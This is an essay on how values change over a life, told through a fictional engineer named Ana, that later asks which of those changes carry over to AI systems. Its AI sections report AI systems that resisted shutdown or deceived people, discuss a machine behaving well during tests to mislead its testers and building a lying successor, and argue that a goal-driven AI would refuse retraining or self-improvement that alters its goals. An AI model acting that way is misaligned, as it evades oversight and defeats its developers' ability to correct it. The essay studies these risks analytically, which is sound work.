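The weights add up to 1, and only the selves who exist in a given life help to score it. If Ana never goes to the capital, the woman she would have become there never exists, so that woman's low opinion of village life doesn't count.

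Suppose Ana has two options. She can study in the capital and become the woman who seldom thinks about the river, or she can train with a builder near the village and put up a plain footbridge. Her values will stay much the same if she trains with the builder. Here is how much each self values each life, with the twelve-year-old speaking for the year her brother drowned:

| Life | Ana at 12 | Ana at 19 | Ana at 29 |
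|---|---|---|---|
| Study in the capital | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| Train near the village | 60 | 50 | 50 |

If Ana trusts her present self most, she might use weights of 0.1 for the past, 0.7 for the present and 0.2 for the future:

- Capital: 0.1 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 + 0.2 × 90 = 33
- Village: 0.1 × 60 + 0.7 × 50 + 0.2 × 50 = 51

She should stay. But the older Ana has most of the life still to live, so perhaps she should count for more. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the result is different:

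- Capital: 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.6 × 90 = 61
- Village: 0.1 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.6 × 50 = 51

Now she should go. If the past keeps its weight of 0.1, the decision switches when the future self's weight passes about 0.46.

The decision therefore depends on the weights. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, argues that Ana should normally give every self some weight, but may ignore one whose values she finds morally abhorrent. She may have to give more weight to a future self who will bear most of the consequences, or to a past self whose sacrifices she benefits from. If she reconsiders at twenty-nine, for example, she may have to give extra weight to the girl who gave up her evenings to study. She may, but need not, give less weight to a self she doesn't recognise as herself. Pettigrew leaves the choice of weights to her within these limits.

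That freedom causes trouble in the case of the hypnotist who offers to replace Ana's wish for a bridge with a wish for a comfortable chair. Keeping her aim scored 0.60, while swapping it scored 0.05 by her present aim and 1 by her later one. If the twelve-year-old agrees with the nineteen-year-old, the weights used in Ana's decision to go to the capital give the swap 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.62. That is higher than 0.60, so she should hire the hypnotist.

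Pettigrew could answer that Ana may give the chair-lover very little weight because she doesn't recognise herself in such a person. But then she decides before doing the calculation that the engineer deserves much more weight than the chair-lover, and she wanted a theory of growth to tell her that.

The averages also assume that all her selves measure value on the same scale, so that 90 from the older Ana means the same as 90 from the younger one. Pettigrew acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether such comparisons make sense.

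He identifies another problem with his own rule: its advice can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. In his example, someone is deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie. If we describe the outcome only as "becoming Sophie's parent", adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. But the parent's feelings about having an introverted or an extroverted daughter will change as Sophie grows up. If we describe those two possibilities separately and give the selves equal weight, adopting scores 0, so the advice reverses.

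Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the person's selves will ever care about. Ana can't do that at nineteen because she doesn't yet have the concept of an acceptable probability of failure, which she may one day care about a great deal.

### Growth as something a person does

So far Ana has faced a single decision, with one fixed self before it and another after it. The philosopher Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), thinks this picture leaves out the long effort through which people usually acquire values.

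A student might take a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music. She doesn't hear the music's beauty yet, so she can't give that as her reason, but she isn't there just for the grade either. She dimly senses that there is something worth hearing, and she knows that her grasp of it is inadequate. Callard calls a reason like this proleptic. It lets a person act rationally for the sake of a value she only partly grasps, provided she expects to grasp it better as she goes on.

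On this view the later self is the person Ana is trying to become, not a stranger whose preferences she has to weigh against her own, and she can already measure her efforts against that later self. Suppose that at nineteen Ana watches a surveyor throw away a morning's work because one reading was slightly off. She can't say what she admires about this, but she wants to be like him. If ten years later she can't bear careless work, she has grown in Callard's sense, and through her own efforts. Her taste for the officials' flattery came about differently, since she never tried to acquire it or thought it was worth having.

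An inkling can be wrong, though. Someone about to join a sect may also sense that its members understand something she doesn't, and may work humbly for years to understand it too. We could count her as aspiring only if what she is after is valuable, but then we need to know which things are valuable, and that brings back the objective standard that Ana has no independent way to consult. Callard explains how it can be rational to start pursuing a value before one fully understands it, but whether that value was worth acquiring is a harder question.

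Her account also doesn't fit the Ana who forgot the river, because that Ana never aspired to forget it. Ullmann-Margalit's terms "opting", "converting" and "drifting" work better here. A person opts only when she makes a big decision in full awareness, knowing that she can't go back and will keep thinking about the life she turned down. Converting is more like being seized by a conviction, so that the old life no longer seems a real option. Ullmann-Margalit doesn't limit it to religion, and quotes William James, who thought that a new love, ambition or patriotic devotion could have the same effect, as could losing one's faith. Drifting happens in small steps. For example, a person takes one job and then another, never thinks of any of them as a choice about who to be, and only afterwards sees how much she has changed.

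Terms like "conversion" and "drift" describe how a change happens, not whether it is good. A drunkard may convert to sobriety, and a shy man may drift into kindness. But someone who drifts never compares the two lives, so neither Parfit's document nor Pettigrew's weights will help her unless she first notices that she is making a choice.

Chang gives the person an even more active part than Callard does. She argues that a person can create a reason by committing herself to something, whereas most philosophers assume that the reasons for a choice exist before it is made. One of her examples is a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up a life of luxury to volunteer in a war zone. The decision may change who the surgeon is before she sees a patient there. If Ana's reasons leave her torn between the capital and the village, she could commit herself to the village, which would give her a new reason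 to stay.

The obvious danger is that people could justify anything by committing to it. Chang describes such an objection from the philosopher Jerry Cohen, in which a Mafioso acquires a reason to shoot someone's kneecaps off just by deciding to do it. She replies that the power to create reasons is limited, so a commitment might break a tie between two good lives but can't make a bad life good.

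### Asking the earlier self, or the later one

A test of growth should at least rule out indoctrination. Suppose a sect takes Ana in during her first lonely winter in the capital. Its members keep her short of sleep, cut her off from her friends and exploit her guilt about her brother. Two years later she is calm and grateful, cares only about her own peace of mind, and has no interest in a bridge.

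If we ask the nineteen-year-old, she rejects the sect with horror, which is the right answer. It also makes sense to give her a veto, because her aims are at risk and nobody has tampered with her yet. *Value drift*, as we have used the term, already depends partly on what she would have approved.

But she would also refuse changes that most people would call growth. Suppose her village has an old feud with the one across the river, and at nineteen she wants the bridge to have a gate that keeps the other villagers out. At university she befriends some of them and comes to want a bridge for everyone, which would have disgusted the younger Ana. She might also approve of a bad change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less. He could manage this by spending more time with his friend Gail, who seems to him to have the balance right.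 His plan seems healthy, but a lonely nineteen-year-old might make the same sort of plan to acquire the sect's certainty.

An online essay, *Self-modification, morality, and drugs*, treats the earlier self's consent to a change as evidence of what she cares about. Most people with hay fever would take a pill that stopped them minding pollen, but Gandhi would refuse one that made him want to kill. The essay suggests that we regard something as morally significant if we would refuse to stop noticing it. One reader replied that the two pills aren't really comparable, because the hay fever pill changes the body's reactions and not the person's values. The test can also reveal only what the younger Ana takes seriously, and she takes the feud very seriously.

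The later Ana has the advantage of having lived both lives, or at least part of both. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who study how governments can steer people's choices, similarly ask whether the people concerned would judge afterwards that they were better off. But the sect passes this test easily, since Ana is grateful to it. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a man adopt a child. The man comes to love the child so much that he is glad of the manipulation even after he learns about it. His gladness is part of what the manipulation produced, so it can't show that the manipulation was all right.

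Later approval can mislead even when nobody is manipulating anyone. Pettigrew, adapting an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, describes Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, her child will be at no risk. She will love whichever child she has and wouldn't swap it for any other. So if she conceives now she will be glad she did, but that future gladness is a terrible reason not to wait.

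In another of his cases, the later self gives no usable advice. Cheragh is wondering whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that the novel will disappoint her, and she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are and she will wish she had.

Requiring both selves to approve would rule out the sect and the blackmailing government, but also the bridge without a gate, because the younger Ana objects to it. The requirement can also allow a bad change. In Pettigrew's example, someone now rates life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If she becomes a parent, she will rate them at 12 and 8. Both selves prefer parenthood, so the change is allowed, yet it would take her from a life she rates very highly to one she hardly values. Averaging the two selves' ratings does better here. With three-quarters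 of the weight on the present self, parenthood scores 99, while staying childless still scores 120 because her ratings would not change.

### Asking a better-informed self

Maybe Ana doesn't know enough either before or after the change. We could ask what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought them through. The ferry is an easy case, because she would accept it once she learned that the river shifts its channel. The test also detects when a sect has changed someone's values by lying. If Ana stopped wanting a bridge because a sect leader told her that the drowned were alive and happy under the water, she would want one again once she learned the truth.

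A sect can change what someone cares about without lying, however, as Ana's did. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, makes this point with an imaginary novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Suppose you are an altruist and learn that it would make you an egoist too. Does your fully informed self have to read it? Before you read it, the change looks like brainwashing, but afterwards you will think the novel opened your eyes, and the facts don't determine which description is right.

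Carlsmith questions the theory that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would value it. He had been inclined to accept this theory. To show how odd such an adviser might be, he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons no human could follow, and says it would be a dreadful mistake to create happy puppies instead. Carlsmith can't tell whether the being has seen something precious or went wrong as it was idealised.

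To decide whether a change of values is growth, a person would need to know which way of improving people is the right one. Full information doesn't settle this, because even someone who knew everything would have to decide how to balance conflicting values, and the result might depend on the order in which they learned things. For example, someone who studied economics and then nursed the sick might end up caring about different things than if they had nursed the sick first.

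Letting Ana choose the method herself may not settle the matter, because she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about the bridge, and her present opinion about methods could be mistaken too. Using the method that her idealised self would choose is circular. An indoctrinated Ana will say that the sect's exercises were an excellent way to see clearly, which illustrates Carlsmith's objection that self-ratification is too easy to achieve.

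He partly accepts the reply that most sensible methods might give roughly the same result, or that a little vagueness does no harm. None of his plausible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake for him. Similarly, if every reasonable way of informing Ana made her drop the gate from her bridge, this would be good evidence that the gate was a mistake. But the choice between a career in the capital and a bridge at home is probably different, since thoughtful, well-informed people choose both.

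Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves can advise us but have no authority over us, and that at some point a person has to decide what to stand for. This is close to Chang's view, and he says he drew on her work. He also admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one. This gap looks serious in the case of the sect, because after joining, Ana may also step back, consider her advisers and decide to stand by what she has become, and if deciding were enough, her new values would be justified.

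### Asking how the change came about

Her decision seems worthless because of what the sect did to her before she made it, which suggests judging the change by the process that led to it rather than by her verdict. Ammann (2023) develops this idea in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays about what influences human values, including AI systems. Ammann calls a change of values legitimate or illegitimate according to how it came about, whatever the new values are.

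In Ammann's examples, everyone ends up loving jazz. Daniel is so bored at a concert that he falls asleep, but he suspects he's missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both are presumably pleased with their new taste. For Ammann, the difference is self-determination. Daniel directed the process and could have slowed it, stopped it or turned back at any point, while the cult worked to take that ability away from Elsa.

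By this standard, Ana's sect is illegitimate from the first sleepless night, and her gratitude doesn't change that. Her new friends from across the river pass the test, even though her younger self would have hated the result. Of all the tests, this one handles indoctrination best, because it doesn't rely on the judgment of anyone the process has changed.

Ammann presents it as a starting point and describes a case it doesn't settle. A recommendation system shows Finley one jazz video after another until Finley is obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company designed the system to serve its own interests, and it may have exploited habits that Finley couldn't easily resist. Ana's firm similarly praises her for long spans and promotes her when she takes on another one, because long spans are profitable.

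Being able to turn back can't be essential in every case. Someone who has a child can't reverse the decision when her values begin to change, but parenthood isn't a form of indoctrination. Ammann accepts that her standard will sometimes rule out good changes. For example, it would normally be illegitimate to press a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful. But she thinks giving up the standard would risk something much worse.

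A legitimate change can also be a change for the worse. Parfit's Russian might lose his ideals without any pressure, by enjoying his dinners a little more each year and reading a little less, even though he could have stopped at any time. If this is decline, as he thought when he was young, the reason must be something other than how he changed. Legitimacy can show that a person's new values are her own, but she and other people still have to argue about whether they are better.

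Ana's own drift only partly passes this test. She was free to go home in any of those ten years, but she could have corrected her course only if she had noticed it changing, and she mostly didn't. If she had gone back to the river every summer, watched people cross, and decided each time that her work mattered more, we might still think she was wrong, but it would be much harder to say that the change had simply happened to her.

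## Which parts of the human case carry over to machines?

Ana's wants changed because she practised her skills, enjoyed praise, joined a profession, learned new concepts and thought about her aims. Her history is evidence about a machine only where the same causes act on it. In a system built on a neural network, they could act during training, when an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, or during use, when the weights normally stay fixed and only its input text changes, including any notes it has saved.

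Developers often use a kind of training called reinforcement learning. The network tries something, a person or a program scores the result, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Commercial language models learn from text first and then go through reinforcement learning too, as the philosopher Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*

### Practice and reward

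After a hundred trips to the same grocery store, some people grow fond of the drive and miss it when they move away. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* uses this example to show how a means can become partly an end.

Reinforcement learning might do something similar to a network. Suppose the network writes computer programs, and scores 1 if the finished program works and 0 if it doesn't. In a simple version, the algorithm changes the weights after each attempt by

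α · (R − b) · ∇ log π

Here R is the attempt's score, b is the average score, and π is the probability the network gave to everything it did in that attempt. The last term is the direction that moves the weights toward making the attempt more probable, and α sets the size of the step. If the average is 0.4, a success gives R − b = 0.6, so everything the network did becomes more likely, including testing the program before handing it in and writing a pointless comment in the first line. A failure gives −0.4 and makes everything in the attempt less likely. If the comment has no effect on success, the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out over many attempts. Testing is more common in successful attempts, so the network learns to do it.

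The formula doesn't include the reason for testing. Afterwards the network may test programs because this helps them work, because it now aims at passing tests, or out of something like habit. All three earn the same reward as long as programs that pass the tests also work. To distinguish them, developers would need to set tasks where the tests are wrong. Some AI systems have deceived people or resisted being shut down, and Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, mentions one more worrying interpretation, that they have come to seek power or survival for its own sake when it was previously only useful for other things. We know how training reinforces a means, but we don't know when that means becomes a final goal.

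The human evidence about timing doesn't carry over to this formula. People enjoy a task more when the reward comes quickly, but the formula gives the first step of an attempt the same credit as the last, so a network could develop a lasting tendency to take steps whose benefit comes much later.

Other algorithms also learn to predict reward, in a way that closely resembles how Ana acquired a taste for official dinners. Suppose an invitation always leads to a panelled room, and the room to praise worth 1. The algorithm starts by predicting 0 for both. Each evening it moves the prediction for the invitation halfway towards the prediction for the room, then moves the prediction for the room halfway towards 1. After one evening the prediction is 0.5 for the room and still 0 for the invitation. After three evenings it is 0.875 for the room and 0.5 for the invitation.

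If the praise stopped, the same rule would lower both numbers again, because they are only forecasts of praise. A stamp collector, by contrast, may go on loving stamps when nobody admires them. Developers also tend to need these forecasts only during training, so an agent in ordinary use doesn't become fonder of praise each time somebody praises it, unless someone keeps training it on its users' approval.

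Writers also disagree about what goal a network has after such training. Dung thinks the reward function, the rule that assigns the scores, determines the system's final goal, at least if having a goal just means behaving in a certain pattern. He describes video-game systems that collected reward by moving in circles forever instead of playing properly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which favoured whatever spread people's genes but produced people who love a few children and have no interest in maximising copies of their genes. Similarly, a network might end up with drives that happened to earn reward, without aiming at reward.

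These views can all fit everything a network does in training but lead to different predictions about what it will do somewhere new. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a network could seem to change its goal when it leaves training, even though its weights are the same. Observers would then be learning what its goal had been all along, just as Ana's friend was if Ana had only ever wanted a safe crossing.

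### Company, concepts and reflection

Ana picked up her colleagues' admiration for long spans partly by working beside them. A network can pick up other people's standards from the text it learns from and from the scores people give its answers. While it is being used, messages from people or other agents can also change what it does. But unlike Ana, who remembers her colleagues the next day, the network loses the effect of those messages if it starts a new task with no saved notes.

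Company can influence a network in known ways, but networks have no known counterpart to the wish to belong, which gives company much of its power over people. Unlike Allport's hostess, a network in use does not become what it pretends to be, because playing a part does not change its weights, though playing it during training can. Asking a network what it wants is not much help. In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, how it would like to be different, and it replied that it would like to remember earlier conversations. They don't treat this as evidence of a wish, because language models will also claim to be hungry.

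Ana's trouble with the word "bridge" carries over more directly, because de Blanc was writing about artificial agents. In Carlsmith's version, a machine with a rule against lying adopts a new picture of the world in which nothing fits its old concept of a lie. Such a change left de Blanc's agent unable to plan, but a neural network produces some output for any input. It would carry on, and its developers might not notice the change. No known mechanism would make it translate the old concept as they would have wished.

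Networks can also reflect in a limited way, since a language model can write out its reasoning and identify a conflict between two of its instructions. The conclusion is lost with the text unless the model saves it or someone uses it for training. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticises its own answers against a list of written principles and revises them, and the revised answers are then used for training. But people wrote the principles, and it is unclear whether a network has anything like the taste for simplicity that leads some people to become utilitarians.

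### How a machine's situation differs from Ana's

Nobody can go back and ask the nineteen-year-old Ana whether she approves of the ferry. But developers can store a network's weights before they change it, ask both versions the same thousand questions, and restore the old one if they dislike the new one's answers. This makes a machine's values easier to preserve than a person's, provided the developers test for them. Zhang and Li kept an edit only if it raised a mathematics score, so an edit that altered the model's values could have passed. A system might also behave well during the tests to mislead the testers, which is one of Carlsmith's main worries.

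Whoever controls a machine's stored copies decides how to use them, so a developer could restore a version whose goals the current machine rejects. Copying also spreads mistakes. As Armstrong remarks in *General Purpose Intelligence*, if someone built an AI with one person's very unusual goal and copied it millions of times, the goal would no longer be unusual.

The comparison also depends on where the machine's goal is stored. If designers write a utility function as a separate part of a program, they can improve the program's planning without changing the function. Armstrong notes that neural networks and human beings have no clear, separate utility function. An update meant to make a network better at engineering may therefore also change its goals, as Ana's studies could change hers. In this respect, Ana is a better guide to a neural network than Omohundro's chess robot is. An agent with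 a goal written in its system prompt falls in between, because retraining leaves the written goal unchanged but the retrained network may interpret it differently.

The size of the change is another reason for caution. Adults' values usually move slowly, but a retraining run can adjust every weight in a network and reward almost anything. Dung argues that a system can learn to do well by more or less any reward function, unless the rewards come too rarely. The edit that ruined one of Fan and colleagues' models destroyed a skill and doesn't measure any change in values, but we clearly can't expect networks to be as stable as people's questionnaire answers. Between training runs, though, a network's weights don't change at all. We should therefore expect long periods of stability with sudden jumps, whereas Ana changed a little every year.

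People also share a brain design. *Orthogonality thesis* points out that we all have a cerebral cortex, a cerebellum and a thalamus, and so occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds. When Ana's mother asks about the bridge every New Year, she relies on a capacity for guilt that nearly all children have. A machine without this shared design may respond quite differently to the same correction.

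Ana's family and friends would also notice if she changed, and some would tell her. Developers can correct a machine much more forcefully, by retraining it, but they may check it less often. Other copies of the same network might overlook a fault they all share. Carlsmith is more hopeful about faults that appear only on strange inputs, because the many copies still working properly could help deal with the few that aren't.

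### Would a maturing machine become kinder?

At nineteen, Ana wanted a gate on the bridge to keep out people from the village across the river, but she dropped the idea after making friends there. Many people become kinder as they learn more, so perhaps a machine would too. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that better-performing AI systems will also be more moral.

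Yudkowsky and Soares reject this hope on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* The book appeared in September 2025, and *IABIED Book Review* quotes its claim that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. (A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human.)

Their case starts from the same premise as the argument for goal preservation, that an agent judges a change to itself by what it wants now. They expect that an AI able to rewrite itself will remove its flaws, but that its present preferences will determine what it counts as a flaw. People treated the goals evolution gave them the same way. When we think about how we would like to be, we go by what we already love, not by what would spread our genes.

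Suppose an AI wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall and is overconfident about biology experiments. It has a reason to correct its overconfidence, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But it has no such reason to stop wanting giant cheesecakes, since wanting them leads it to make them, which is what it wants. A person would get bored, but boredom is a feature of human psychology that the machine may not have.

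According to Yudkowsky and Soares, people often feel both spite and a wish to get along, and the wiser ones tend to settle the conflict in favour of getting along. They can do that because the wish was already there. A machine's conflict might be between a drive that worsens its users' delusions and another that leads it to make things up, and it could settle that conflict without becoming any kinder. Even among people, a serial killer who becomes cleverer and more disciplined will probably just become more dangerous. Some people who could edit their own brains would also change themselves for the worse and never want to change back, as happens with drug addiction.

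They add that small early differences can grow. They know several people who trace their adult philosophy to one thought they had on a particular day at about age six. If something had stopped those people from having the thought on Tuesday, they might not have had it on Thursday, or it might not have mattered as much. A machine that is starting to modify itself could likewise have a stray thought that determines what it becomes.

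The cheesecake example is a good argument that intelligence alone won't make a machine kind. But people don't always follow the rule behind it, that present preferences fully determine where reflection leads. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe people who at first saw no reason to care about slaves from outside their tribe and later decided that slavery mattered. The two writers see this as a change in whom those people ultimately cared about. A machine's preferences may not fully determine where its reflection leads either. That is little comfort, though, because a machine could change in countless ways and only a few lead to kindness.

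The claim that small differences grow has weaker support. It rests on what adults remember about being six, and people's memories of how they changed may be unreliable. Developers could test the claim directly in machines by starting two copies from the same weights, removing one early thought from the second, and seeing how different the copies become.

### Does a machine need the right values to be safe?

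Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic when he published his essay, accepts much of this. He thinks machines built by current methods may well have strange motives. He also grants that if a superintelligence pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could, people would find the result almost worthless. But he thinks developers should aim instead for a machine that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Such a machine can be safe without wanting the same future we do.

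The AI's most important motives would be desires about conduct. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The two concepts differ in some cases, but the second AI is still safe if they agree in the cases it meets. Two honest people may also disagree about whether some far-fetched act would be a lie, and we can trust both. Similarly, a program can recognise photographs of cats well enough without sharing our exact concept of a cat. If we asked it to design the most catlike image possible, a small error in its concept would matter much more, because the program would be searching for whatever fits that concept best.

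Natural selection could not give people the goal of spreading their genes directly, because for most of history nobody had the concept. Language models, by contrast, are trained early on an enormous amount of human writing that uses words like "honesty". Carlsmith thinks this makes human concepts more likely to shape the models' motives, though he agrees that a machine can understand honesty without caring about it.

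Carlsmith also argues that the usual theoretical arguments that slightly wrong values lead to terrible results would apply to two people with slightly different values, and even to one person at two ages. By that reasoning, Ana at nineteen should expect that Ana at twenty-nine, given unlimited power, would make a nearly worthless world. He leaves open both the possibility that the arguments prove too much and the possibility that we should be more afraid of people with unlimited power. He also admits that AIs differ from people far more than people differ from one another.

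His proposal is harder to rely on when the machine can modify itself. As with Ana and the persuasion coach, a machine's honesty may give it no reason to stay honest. Carlsmith's honest agent would refuse to lie now even if refusing would predictably lead it to tell five lies later, and it might accept an update that would make it a liar if accepting it required no lie. He sees a similar problem with successors, since an AI that won't lie might build another AI to lie for it. He suggests that developers who can stop a machine from resisting shutdown can probably also stop it from creating disobedient successors. That may be true, but then the machine needs a separate motive to protect its honesty.

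A machine can also follow every rule it has and still do harm. If its owner tells it to make money for ten years without lying, it may find a ruinous plan that requires no lies. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay argued that rules of conduct hold better in people because human brains reward us for thinking of ourselves as good members of our group. Current training might give a machine only an outer layer of rules around a planner that pursues results. If so, we can infer little from Ana's honesty about whether a machine would stay honest. Carlsmith calls it extremely scary to rely on powerful machines with strange motives, and hopes that less powerful ones can help us find a better method.

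### Machines that are unsure what they want

The computer engineer Wei Dai has suggested that advanced machines might tend to amend their goals. Perhaps nobody can build a highly intelligent system that pursues a fixed set of final goals. If every practical design produces machines as confused about their goals as people are, those machines will have to work out what they want by something like philosophy. They would change their goals on purpose, not by accident, because they had never been sure of them.

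The argument for goal preservation applies only to an agent that already has a definite aim to judge by, so Dai's suggestion doesn't contradict it. At nineteen, Ana hadn't settled whether she wanted a bridge or just a way across, so she had no definite goal to protect when she learned about the ferry. Similarly, a developer can't write "happiness" into a program as a basic term, so a machine with a complex goal would have to learn what the goal means and might keep revising its answer.

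In an exchange with Armstrong, Dai noticed that minds that can improve their own decision methods by philosophical reasoning also tend to choose their goals that way. If both depend on one ability, a machine may not be able to become very powerful without starting to question its goals. He thought a dislike of arbitrary choices was part of that ability, so a machine that has it might reject paperclips as an arbitrary goal. Armstrong replied that the philosophical progress he could see helps people make better decisions given a goal, but doesn't give them better goals. An agent that knows exactly what it wants can also admit that its goal is arbitrary and keep it anyway, since dropping the goal wouldn't help achieve it.

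Dai's evidence comes from very few kinds of mind, and only humans do philosophy. Even if he is right, uncertainty wouldn't make a machine gentle. Carlsmith points out that a machine unsure of what its owner really wants has an incentive to find out, perhaps by scanning the owner's brain, and may stop accepting correction once it thinks it knows.

### Could intelligence correct a bad goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence, whether high or low, puts almost no limit on what its final goals can be. Armstrong defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can *exist* with almost any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what they are.

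One of his arguments uses an oracle, a superintelligent machine that only answers questions. Suppose an ordinary machine that wants paperclips is connected to the oracle, asks it which action would produce the most paperclips, and then takes that action. Together they form a superintelligent agent that wants paperclips, so anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible must also think the oracle is impossible. Another argument concerns machines that build better machines. If all of them ended up with the same goal, this would have to happen even to builders who knew about the danger and did everything they could to prevent it.

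Armstrong says that he isn't trying to show how goals and intelligence vary over time. Even if there could be a superintelligent paperclip maker, a particular machine that starts out wanting paperclips might lose the goal as it improves. He adds that failing to keep a goal wouldn't make machines agree with one another, since accidents could just as easily make their goals more varied. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people often argue that clever, badly motivated machines are possible, then treat this as showing that we should expect them.

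Moral realists, who think there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone believes, can reply that a superintelligence would discover those facts. The machine would then be motivated to act well if internalism is also true, the view that sincerely judging something to be right always brings some motivation to do it. Dung reports a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism. The argument depends on both views, and Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists.

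He also argues that the reply rests on a misunderstanding of internalism, which is a view about what counts as a moral judgment. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, a strict internalist will say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. That may be the correct description, but the machine has killed everyone either way.

The realist might answer that a mind able to reason about everything else should be able to see that some goals are foolish. Parfit imagined a man who dislikes pain in the normal way but never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Even if no fully rational person would be like him, the man predicts his pain correctly and plans well for what he cares about, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. *The domain of orthogonality* quotes Bostrom's response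 that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if every fully rational agent would understand the moral facts and be moved by them. A machine could plan superbly without being fully rational in that sense.

The objection also has an empirical version. Dung describes an argument by the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Railton cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. If he is right, a machine that became very capable would usually become good at moral reasoning too. Dung answers that such a machine could write excellent papers on ethics without wanting to follow them.

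He then has to explain why people often reconsider their final goals if machines would not. He suggests that people's final goals may really be basic drives such as hunger, which nobody revises. This seems wrong, because hunger strikers override that drive for a cause, and on this account Ana's concern for the villagers wouldn't be a final goal at all. He also suggests, more plausibly, that people's reasoning may help to form their goals, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward function comes from outside and the system's reasoning has no part in choosing it. But he leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks from any reward function. If only some reward functions would work, that would limit the goals such a machine could have.

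### Sorting the comparisons

Here are the main things that someone might infer about a machine from Ana:

| What happened to Ana | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| She refused the hypnotist because she wanted the bridge | Yes, for a machine that wants a definite future outcome and foresees the change | The reason doesn't depend on anything human |
| Learning engineering could disturb her other aims | Yes, for neural networks | Skills and aims have no clearly separate places |
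| New knowledge made her old aim ambiguous | Yes | Any agent can outgrow the concepts in which it holds its goal |
| Her general values changed slowly | No | One retraining run can alter every weight |
| She became kinder as she matured | No, if greater intelligence is the only reason given | She already cared about people, and she made friends across the river |
| She came to love engineering by doing it | Depends on the training | The algorithm must keep running and reward the means |
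| Her colleagues' standards became hers | Depends on memory and training | Otherwise each new task starts without them |
| She questioned what she wanted | Depends on how definite the goal is | A machine with a clear goal may have no motive to question it |

Developers can change some of these answers without designing a new kind of machine. For example, a company might sell an agent with fixed weights and no stored notes, so its customers' opinions have no lasting effect on it. If the company then starts retraining the agent weekly on customers' ratings, the agent could acquire their standards much as Ana acquired her colleagues'.

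## Would a machine that cares about its goal decline to improve itself?

If an agent could foresee that retraining on customers' ratings would make it lose its goal, it would have a reason to refuse the training, even if the training would also make it more capable. Bostrom expects almost any agent to pursue both self-improvement and goal preservation, but the two sometimes conflict.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that most machines able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to. People worry about building a machine more capable than they are because it might have different goals and push them aside. An improved machine could threaten the machine it came from in the same way. Salib claims only that a capable agent with a goal would act as if it were afraid, not that it would feel fear.

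Salib posted a first version of the paper in May 2023. He credits an earlier paper by the economist Joshua Gans, whose model assumed that an AI could improve itself only by building specialised helpers to gather power, and that it had no way to make them share its goals. Salib drops both assumptions. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short essay, goes further than Salib, who calls self-improvement only "somewhat unlikely". It concludes that runaway improvement by a machine with the wrong goals is impossible unless the machine can control its successor's goals.

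He claims that a machine has reason to fear its improved version, that it will probably recognise this danger before it can remove it, and that machines that want to hold back from improving themselves could do so together.

### What could go wrong with an improved version

Suppose a machine that makes paperclips builds a more powerful machine to collect steel, and the steel collector soon starts taking apart the computers that the paperclip maker runs on. Giving the new machine the paperclip maker's goal wouldn't help if that goal refers to whoever holds it. If each machine's goal is to maximise the paperclips that *it* makes, they compete for steel, and the newer machine is better at competing.

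The paperclip maker could instead retrain itself with the same reward function its developers used. But a network may never have learned the goal its reward function was supposed to teach. In Salib's example, training rewarded the machine for paperclips, and it came to value bending metal. After retraining, it discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The new version scores higher on the reward function, but the old version would have seen the new one as a disaster, because casting uses up metal that could have been bent.

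Researchers have observed a small case of this. They trained an AI in a virtual world where each key opened one chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. There were always more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key. When they put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

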